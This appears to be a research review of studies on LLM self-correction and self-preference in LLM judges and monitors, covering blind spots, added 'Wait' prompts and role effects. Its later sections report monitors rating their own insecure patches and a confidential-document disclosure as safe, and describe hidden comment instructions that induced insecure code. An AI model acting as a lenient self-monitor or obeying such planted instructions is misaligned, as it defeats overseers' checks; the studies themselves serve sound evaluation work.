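Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the three abilities separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of errors. The hint in the fifth column of figures was the model's own guess at the faulty step.

| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Errors noticed | Corrected | Corrected with hint | Corrected within three rounds |
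|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 67.9 |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy–correction paradox. He argues that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weak models make more calculation slips, which are easy to fix on review.

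The single-round result is too uncertain to need an explanation, because DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors and 3 more would have put it level with GPT-3.5. The difference over three rounds is too large to be due to chance. But only wrong answers entered the loop, and Li reports each model's highest correction rate across the rounds, so repeated attempts could raise the figure without any penalty for changing right answers to wrong ones.

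Even if the pattern is real, the strong model's errors need not be deeper than the weak model's. Suppose that every model repairs 40 per cent of its slips and 10 per cent of its misunderstandings. A weak model makes 100 slips and 50 misunderstandings, and repairs 45 of the 150 errors, or 30 per cent. A strong model makes 5 slips and 25 misunderstandings, and repairs an average of 4.5 of the 30, or 15 per cent. The strong model is as good at repairing each kind of error and makes fewer of both. Its overall repair rate is lower only because a larger share of its errors are misunderstandings, which are harder to repair.

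Comparing the models on problems that both got wrong would help decide between these accounts. If the strong model still repaired fewer, its errors would be harder to fix for some reason other than the mix of problems. Li does not report that comparison, but does report that calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 per cent of DeepSeek's, which fits either account. The models also classified their own errors, so these figures are unreliable where a model couldn't find its mistake.

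Li's rates of noticing errors also need careful interpretation, because he tested the models only on wrong answers. A model that rejected every answer would score 100 per cent. By the same measure, GPT-4 would score 93.5 per cent on the wrong colourings in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, even though it also rejected almost every valid one. GPT-3.5's 81.5 per cent in Li's test may therefore reflect an ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, or just a tendency to reject answers.

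Claude noticed a tenth of its errors but corrected nearly three tenths, probably because it solved the problem again when asked to correct its solution. But a model that doesn't recognise its mistakes can't choose which answers to leave alone, and under the break-even rule that choice determines whether revision helps. The hints lowered the correction rates of Claude and GPT-3.5, presumably because they often pointed to the wrong step. Li's abstract reports that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

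### One thought at a time

Samanta and colleagues suspected that models locate errors badly because an ordinary chain of thought has no clear steps to point to. Their method, Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts), builds the steps in from the start:

1. The model writes one thought, meaning a single observation, calculation or deduction. The program stops it at the end of the paragraph and asks for the next, until it reaches an answer.
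2. The model, or an oracle label, judges whether the answer is right. If so, the loop ends.
3. If not, the model reads its numbered thoughts and names the first wrong one.
4. The program deletes that thought and all later ones.
5. The model continues from what remains, and the loop returns to the second step.

In one example, Qwen 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It used an unsuitable method in thought 3 but identified thought 4 as the error. The restart kept the unsuitable method and produced another wrong answer. The model then identified thought 3 as the error, used a different formula and got the right distance, 7.

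Samanta and colleagues tested eight models on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. When a model backed up to a point before its first error, it was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as when the error stayed in the text. This ratio probably overstates the effect of location, because three Claude models identified the first errors by consensus, and problems whose errors are easy to locate may also be easier to solve.

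With an oracle label in the second step, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. It corrected about a third more wrong solutions than a version in which the model read the same solution as continuous text and quoted the faulty passage. Part of that advantage is mechanical, since attempts to locate an error failed outright 27 per cent of the time with continuous text, for instance because the quotation matched nothing in the solution, compared with under 1 per cent with numbered thoughts.

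The table compares the oracle gains with those of the autonomous version, in which the model answers verification questions about its solution and uses the resulting comments in its next attempt. The first two numeric columns show percentages for the model's first verdicts. The other columns show gains in percentage points, and the oracle and vote gains are calculated from the published accuracies.

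| Model | Wrong answers noticed | Right answers accepted | Gain with oracle | Gain on its own | Gain from a ten-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54 | 76 | 29.1 | −0.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 8B | 76 | 68 | 30.6 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama 70B | 43 | 93 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 35 | 90 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 52 | 90 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 46 | 92 | 14.6 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
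| GPT-OSS 20B | 79 | 91 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85 | 96 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 5.0 |

The oracle column gives the method an unfair advantage over voting, because the loop had up to ten attempts with correct answers protected from revision, while the vote used no labels. A fair comparison would be pass@10, which Samanta and colleagues do not report. The autonomous column is a fairer match for the vote, and there all six Llama and Qwen models gained more from voting. Without the oracle, they lost most or all of the loop's benefit, so the weak step was judging their own answers. Llama 8B noticed three quarters of its wrong answers but also rejected a third of its right ones.

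OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models gained far more than they did from voting. They also had the most accurate verdicts, but that accuracy can't fully explain their gains, because GPT-OSS 120B gained more on its own than with a perfect oracle. The oracle runs didn't pass on any comments, and when Samanta and colleagues removed the comments from the autonomous version too, its gain fell from 22.2 points to 12.0.

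The comments may have contained much of the solution. The GPT-OSS models had to skip the private reasoning they normally write before their first answers, which averaged about 550 tokens. Verification then used more than 10,000 tokens per problem, and its instructions told the model to work out the answer to each question. An older method that rewrites the whole answer from such feedback gained nearly as much, about 15 and 20 points. A good part of the improvement therefore probably comes from solving the problem properly the second time, after a first answer well below the model's best.

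### Where the weak point varies

Noticing errors is usually the step that fails in these experiments, and false alarms do as much damage as missed errors. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6 per cent of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found fault with a correct solution. Checking a solution to these problems takes nearly the same knowledge and care with numbers as producing it.

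Which step fails depends on the task. In Blocksworld, where the rules are explicit, a systematic check removes most of the difficulty in noticing errors. In Mystery Blocksworld, planning remains the limit even with such a check. On MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini couldn't repair most errors even when the faulty passages were marked. Tao and colleagues likewise found no single point of failure. Models had some ability to detect their own errors on multiple-choice mathematics but little on film ratings, and their ability to repair known errors varied from model to model.

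## Do models correct an error in someone else's text that they let stand in their own?

A model may miss its own mistake because it cannot recognise the mistake anywhere, or because it fails to recognise it only in its own text. Self-Correction Bench (Tsui, 2025; revised 2026) tests this by placing the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's reply. If the model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of knowledge cannot be the reason.

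### The same mistake in two places

In one version, the user's message contains a question followed by a wrong solution, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong solution appears at the start of the model's own turn, so the model continues from where it ends. The model did not write the error in either version. A judge model then checks whether the final answer is right.

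Tsui used three sets of problems. SCLI5 has trivial errors, such as the answer 3 to "What is 1 + 1?". For GSM8K-SC, a language model put one mistake into a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has harder mathematics and more realistic errors. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers for 14 open-weight, non-reasoning models. The last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the wrong solution in the model's reply.

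| Test set | Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the relative shortfall the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

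Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly answered 97.4 per cent of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in the user's message and 65.5 per cent when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot is the relative drop, 1 − 65.5/97.4, or 33 per cent. Across the three sets, its blind spot averaged 41.4 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent for the 14 open-weight models.

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial errors, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98 per cent of those in its own reply, while Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected about one in 286. Because the blind spot is a ratio of two accuracies, it can also be large when both are low. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89 per cent on PRM800K-SC, but it corrected only 18 per cent of the errors even when they were the user's.

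The two versions differ in more than role. A model must respond to a user's message, and it can get the right answer by solving the problem afresh without noticing the error, whereas it can stop if its own reply already ends in an answer. Tsui acknowledges that this design changes both role and position in the conversation, and therefore makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

### One added word

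Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, from 64.5 per cent to about 7. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", DeepSeek V3 rose from 57 to 90 per cent accuracy across the three sets, close to the 91 per cent of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. (Reasoning models often write such words unprompted, and most of those that Tsui tested had a small blind spot or none.)

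"Wait" contains no hint about where the error is or how to fix it, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes. But every solution in the benchmark is wrong, so "Wait" works as an oracle label, and the retention rate can't be measured because there are no right answers. The benchmark therefore can't show whether adding "Wait" to every answer would raise accuracy.

### Training data almost without corrections

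Tsui attributes this difference to the examples used to turn a text predictor into an assistant, which rarely contain corrections. People write polished example answers, and those who compare answers prefer ones without false starts. The model therefore learns to respond to mistakes in users' messages but gets almost no examples of replies that correct their own mistakes.

To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0 per cent, averaged over the three sets. Fewer than 2 per cent of the traces were about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned to correct itself in general rather than to do more arithmetic.

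Some of the fall occurred because the fine-tuned model corrected fewer of the user's errors on two of the sets (56 per cent instead of 65 on GSM8K-SC), which shrinks the ratio without any gain in self-correction. Most of the improvement is real, though, since accuracy with the error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent on GSM8K-SC and from 13.6 to 61.9 on SCLI5. The experiment is good evidence that adding corrections to the training data can close much of the gap, but weaker evidence that their absence caused it, because training could also compensate for a problem with another cause.

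### Changing the role from the inside

Tsui also looked for the effect of the chat role inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Let *h* be the activations at the last token of the error. Averaging over many problems gives the difference between the two versions:

*d* = average of (*h* with the error in the model's reply − *h* with the error in the user's message)

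Tsui then gave the models errors in their own replies and subtracted a multiple of *d* from the activations at that one token in layer 13. This left the text unchanged but moved the internal state towards the one that a user's error produces. On GSM8K-SC, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9 per cent to 13.5 when Tsui subtracted 2*d*, and to 25.8 with 3*d*. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at about 2 per cent, and adding *d* reduced it to zero. The direction from GSM8K-SC also worked on the other two sets, except that Qwen gained little on the trivial errors, where its blind spot was already small.

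So something in the model's representation of the conversation makes it less likely to correct errors. This explains only part of the gap, because Llama reached 65.2 per cent when the error was in the user's message. Larger changes also had side effects, and at 5*d* Llama's accuracy on the trivial errors dropped back from 48.6 to 27.3 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of position and role either, because *d* reflects both.

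In both models, "Wait" shifted the activations along *d* by less than a tenth of *d* on average, so the word must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned from ordinary text that a reconsideration tends to follow "Wait".

### What happens with a model's own errors

The 64.5 per cent figure is for planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as the share of mistakes that models fail to correct in normal use. Planted errors usually appear in problems that the model could have solved, while a model's own errors appear in problems it got wrong and were plausible enough for the model to generate.

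Tsui therefore took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and showed them to the same models as if the user had written them. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent, depending on the model and the source of the problems. In one collection, Qwen 2.5 7B corrected 6.4 per cent of its own errors, compared with 57.6 per cent of the planted errors in PRM800K-SC. The problems were not the same, but even without the olympiad-level ones, the 6.4 per cent rises only to 12.5.

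Tsui regards these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. That is reasonable, because a model may also fail to use what it knows when correcting a user's text. But a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck, so some of these corrections might have happened regardless of whose text contained the error.

Planted errors can also be easy to spot because some of them contradict the question. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. Llama 3.3 70B began a solution, another model changed the 1.2 to 1.5, and Llama continued from the altered text. It soon wrote that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, and corrected the rate. A reader can find this error without solving the problem.

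Silver and colleagues stopped each model after 100 tokens and inserted the error into the unfinished solution. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B solved a little over 40 per cent of the GSM8K problems, down from about 95 per cent without the error. Two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters solved about 10 per cent. Larger models can therefore recover without a change of role or an added "Wait".

Models without reasoning training did about as well whether they or another model had written the passage around the error. Llama solved 43.1 per cent of problems after its own altered text and 46.4 per cent after the other model's. Both passages were part of Llama's reply, so this fits Tsui's view that the role a text appears under matters more than who wrote it.

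### Naming the error and getting the answer right

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested more roles. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the private reasoning of a model acting as an agent, and kept the tasks on which the model continued without objecting. They then repeated the claim, byte for byte, in a user's message, as a calculator's output or in a block of the system message marked "memory", leaving the original in place. In every condition, they used a final message to ask the model to audit its reasoning and identify anything wrong.

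The main measure was how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 items, at least one of the outside roles raised this rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the other two of the 12 combinations, the models already named the error 67 and 77 per cent of the time without any change of role, which left less room for improvement.

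This does not measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues also checked the final answers to the mathematics problems for two of the models, and the results look quite different. All figures are percentages.

| Where the false claim appears | Qwen 2.5 72B names the error | Qwen's final answer is right | Llama 3.3 70B names the error | Llama's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
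| Also in a user's message, after "Wait," | 40.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Also as a calculator's output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Also in a memory block | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Llama never named the error but got 70 per cent of the final answers right, because it recalculated without saying so. The memory block made it name the error 87 per cent of the time, but it got fewer final answers right. None of the changes in final accuracy is statistically significant, though 30 items are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The plausible range for the change with the memory block is from a loss of 33 percentage points to a gain of 7.

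The outside roles therefore did not reliably help users who only want the answer. Naming the error matters more in a system that logs faults or passes intermediate results to other programs.

The experiment adds a second copy of the claim, which might help only by drawing attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen by repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate from 16.7 to only 23.3 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for the memory block. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors did no better. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to treat it as a separate object that they can name and reject, an ability the researchers call addressability.

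Another of their controls suggests that the role alone has less effect than the paper's title implies. When they kept the system role but replaced the word "memory" with the meaningless tag "xqzy", the rate was 30.0 per cent. With plain brackets around the claim and no role, it was 33.3 per cent. Much of the memory block's effect therefore comes from the meaning of the word. The measure may also favour outside roles, because a model can easily write "the memory is wrong" but has no such obvious source to blame for an error in its own reasoning.

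The same contrast appeared when Chen and colleagues tried to mislead the models. On problems that Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim 83 per cent of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3 per cent when it came from an outside role. Its resistance to outside claims also depended on the instructions, since adding one sentence that told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the latter figure to 70 per cent.

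### Missing ability or ability not triggered

If models can correct themselves but don't, changing the role or adding a word like "Wait" should get them to fix most of their own errors too, at least on problems they can solve. Their errors should remain in any role if they lack the ability. Li's suggestion that strong models are left with "deeper" errors is a version of this second view.

The first view is clearly right about a large share of the failures on planted errors, but Tsui's 4.3 to 10.8 per cent favours the second view for models' own errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) helps to show why, because all the errors in it are the models' own.

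Theron had four models solve mathematics problems in numbered steps and state their confidence after each one. He kept the problems that a model solved in some attempts but not in others, which showed that it was able to solve them. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step, where the models' average stated confidence was between 95 and 100 per cent. Given a right step and a wrong one from the same position in a solution, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the wrong step 50 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

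Theron then cut the solutions off after the first wrong step and let the models continue, either with nothing added or after the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with k set to the number of the wrong step. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. The last column, calculated from his counts, gives the share of successful attempts among all the models' usable attempts at these problems.

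| Model | Continued unchanged | Continued after the "Wait" sentence | All attempts at these problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.4 | 37.0 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 35.2 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 13.3 | 42 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.0 | 43.0 | 60 |

The sentence helped every model, and Phi-4 enormously, so the models had some ability to repair errors that they didn't use without it. But it also revealed that there was an error and where it was. Even so, more than half of the errors remained in every case. The models would probably have done better starting over, although the comparison is rough because wrong solutions come more often from harder problems.

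The result is compatible with both views of noticing. The models may have been unable to recognise the errors, or they may have registered some doubt internally that their stated percentages did not reflect. Theron suggests that showing each model its own partial solution in a separate conversation would help distinguish these possibilities, but he did not run that test.

He did measure what false doubt costs. After a right step, he replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95 or 10 per cent. The lower number reduced Llama's final accuracy from 81.8 to 68.8 per cent, a loss of 13.0 points. After a wrong step, the lower number gained 10.2 points. If a detector decides when to insert the doubt, the share of its alarms that must be correct for the policy to break even is

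loss on right steps ÷ (gain on wrong steps + loss on right steps) = 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0) = 56 per cent

Llama's own stated confidence fell noticeably at fewer than one in ten of its errors, so it could not serve as that detector.

Together, the experiments suggest that small models leave most of their own errors uncorrected because they do not recognise them, and a minority because nothing prompts them to check. These proportions may not hold for larger models. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 88 per cent of the realistic planted errors when they were in the user's message and 58 per cent when they were in its own reply, but Tsui did not test it on errors it had made itself.

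An application can easily use the role effect by pasting a model's draft into a new conversation as the user's text. Whether this would raise accuracy is unknown, because neither Tsui nor Chen and colleagues measured how many correct claims the models would reject when the claims were presented as someone else's.

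## Do models rate an output more leniently when it appears to be their own?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to prefer its own answers to another model's. It is a bias only when the model's own answers don't deserve the higher mark. But if a model rates the same text higher just because the text seems to be its own, a difference in quality can't justify the higher rating. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named this fault in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Unlike the role experiments with planted errors, their study had models rate good work as well as bad.

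### The same patch in three settings

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models as monitors, which check an agent's work or actions for mistakes and risks. In one task, a model wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source software. It then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, in one of three settings:

- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
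- Previous turn: the patch appears in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: a new conversation starts with a user's message that contains the patch, without attributing it to the model.

The software's own tests determined which patches worked. The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

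The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one positive and one negative example, the model therefore put about 1 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in the previous-turn setting and 11 in the same-turn setting.

Adding two points to every patch's rating would not have changed the AUROC, because the order would have stayed the same. The AUROC fell because failing patches gained more than passing ones, which a developer can't fully undo by raising the pass mark. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave these ratings, but either way the comparison uses one model's ratings of its own patches.

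### Unsafe code and risky actions

In a second code task, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in the software's comments to make models write insecure patches, and kept only the patches that were insecure. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be the monitor's own work. The task included no safe patches, so it did not test for false alarms.

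The bias also appeared when models used a computer. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. These are extreme cases, but large shifts toward a higher risk rating were five to ten times rarer than large shifts toward a lower one, so noise in the ratings is a poor explanation.

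Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning in the insecure-code task did not consistently reduce the bias. The study used only short tasks and did not cover long sessions in which an agent acts over many turns.

### Why fixed examples miss the effect

Developers commonly test a monitor on a fixed set of labelled examples that it usually didn't write. Khullar and colleagues imitated such a test by placing another model's patches in the monitor's own turn, and the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn settings. A developer relying on that result would expect nearly perfect ratings, but the AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92 when the model checked its own work. Across pairs of models, too, ratings rose most when the rater was also the author.

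Models can be more lenient toward output presented as their own even when they did not produce it. In 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, monitors still underestimated some risks when the actions appeared as their own. With ready-made essays, the average rating shifted in different directions for different models. Tests on ready-made examples are therefore unreliable, and a developer has to test a monitor on what it has just written.

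This seems to conflict with Tsui's benchmark, in which models often failed to correct errors that someone else had planted in their replies. But Tsui tested whether a model would correct an error without being asked to look for one, whereas Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating. A direct request may be enough to make a model critical of text that someone else put in its turn, but not of text it wrote itself.

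### Do "yours" and "another's" labels have the same effect?

Khullar and colleagues also showed models an insecure patch in a user's message and changed only the stated author, attributing the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average risk ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The shifts were much larger when the model rated a patch it had just written.

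Chae, Kim and colleagues reported in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) that labels alone change ratings. To rule out writing style as a cause, they had ten models choose from existing text instead of writing their own. Each model chose 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

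Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. This advantage disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges whose marks barely varied.

They then took pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had marked almost equally. The judge saw each selection labelled as "your own selection" and, in a separate run, as the work of "another language model". Marks were 0.43 points higher with the first label, whether or not the label was true. Compared with their unlabelled marks, six judges gave higher marks under the first label and lower marks under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised marks under the first label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both.

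| | Khullar and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material for the label test | Patches with a known security flaw | Selections of story ingredients, with no right answer |
| Difference between labels | Usually under 0.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10 | 0.43 points on a scale of 1 to 7 |
| Difference as a share of the scale | Usually under 5% | 7% |
| Work in the judge's own turn | Tested, with a much larger effect | Not tested |

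The two results differ less than they seem to. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because they compare it with the effect of placing the output in the model's own turn. Chae and colleagues made no such comparison, and their 4,800 ratings were enough to establish a small average shift with confidence.

Much of the remaining difference may come from the material being judged, because originality leaves more room for opinion than a security flaw does. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall marks by only 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and it lowered the marks for feasibility. Labels also had uneven effects in an older experiment, reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). On one set of news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary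 carried their own label, even when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on another set.

The judges in the August study were also newer models, which may respond differently to labels. Testing these models on code with known faults would show whether the choice of model or the material being judged affects the ratings more.

### When is self-preference deserved?

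Tests with known answers can separate deserved self-preference from bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 96.6 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model preferred it to the right one in 86 per cent of cases.

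Both can be true because the model was seldom the one in error. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such cases, and it always prefers its own answer in those 96. If it also prefers its own answer in 86 per cent of the 4 cases where it is wrong, it does so about 99.4 times in total and is right in 96 of them, or 96.6 per cent. A judge can therefore look very reliable overall while missing most of its own mistakes.

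Favouritism may not explain that 86 per cent, because a model that answers a question wrongly would probably misjudge anybody's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours its own work should vote for its own wrong answer more often than for the substitute. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference disappeared under this control. The result held, though with more noise, when they used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge.

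The remaining 10 per cent is an average of widely varying results. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 54 per cent of its vote, 20 points more than it gave the substitutes. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23 points on MMLU but none on MATH-500. Most of the smaller models had little or no excess on either benchmark. Large models make few errors to test (Qwen made only 20 on MATH-500), so the individual figures are rough. Still, the excess tends to be greater in larger models.

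Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that models trained to reason at length showed this bias least. Using their control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases, but that Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they used it. Reasoning may therefore make a judge better at answering the question without making it fairer to others' answers.

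Newer models can be much more lenient towards their own failures. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The table shows how often four of the models predicted a pass for programs that failed.

| Judge | Judge's own programs | Programs by unrelated models |
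|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failure as a pass in its own program as in an unrelated model's. Part of this gap probably arose because GPT-5's programs failed few tests and those failures were harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups. On IFEval, where the judges checked simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges marked their own failures as passes about as often as other models' failures.

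Even the GPT-5 figure does not prove that the model favours its own programs. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it will write the wrong program, and it will approve that program if it misreads the problem the same way when judging. Grouping programs by how hard they are for 12 judges to assess doesn't control for a misunderstanding that only one of them has. Comparing GPT-5's verdicts on its own programs with its verdicts on other models' programs that contain the same mistake would help to separate favouritism from repeated misreading.

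### Recognition, familiarity or commitment?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference.

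Tests with known answers give some support to the idea that models are more lenient toward outputs they recognize as their own. Pombal and colleagues found that on LiveCodeBench, nine open-weight judges were 1.88 times as likely to excuse a failure in their own program as in an unrelated one when they identified the program as theirs, and 0.72 times as likely when they did not. But the difference was much smaller on IFEval, and when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave less support to their own inferior summaries than to other models' inferior summaries.

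Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour their own outputs because the text is familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. Using chatbot answers that people had already compared, they found that most models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so the model would favour it even without recognising it. Wataoka and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in GPT-4, but could not test their explanation on that model because they could not obtain its perplexities. Pombal and colleagues found no comparably clear link with perplexity in their own data.

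The patch has the same wording in every setting, so familiar wording alone can't explain self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier reply acts as a commitment, much as people defend a course of action because they chose it. Commitment explains why it matters that the patch appears in the model's own turn. But a patch written by another model usually had much less effect when placed in that turn, so the text must matter too. Perhaps the model treats an earlier reply as its own only if the reply also reads like something it would write. This remains a guess, because Khullar and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states.

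### What a fresh context can and cannot fix

The simplest remedy is to copy the output into a new conversation and ask for a review there. Khullar and colleagues recommend this even though a follow-up question in the same conversation would take less computation, since the system can reuse earlier work. Given the results of Chae and colleagues, it also seems best not to name an author, because the "own" label can make a judge too lenient and the "another language model" label may make it reject good work.

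In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the remedy. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 outputs, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. In the table, recall is the percentage of planted errors that a review found, precision is the percentage of its findings that matched a planted error, and F1 combines the two, also as a percentage.

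| Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, output only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Fresh context, output and original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation, but not clearly better than a single review (*p* = 0.26). However, Song left out one of the three runs of single reviews because he could not confirm that its records were unedited model output. With that run included, the fresh review would have been clearly better than a single review too. The fresh reviews were in English and those in the same conversation were in Korean, which may have affected both the reviews and the scoring.

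Song's experiment may also understate how much a fresh context helps a model with its own mistakes, because the errors were planted. In Khullar and colleagues' code task, the bias mostly disappeared when the model hadn't written what it was rating.

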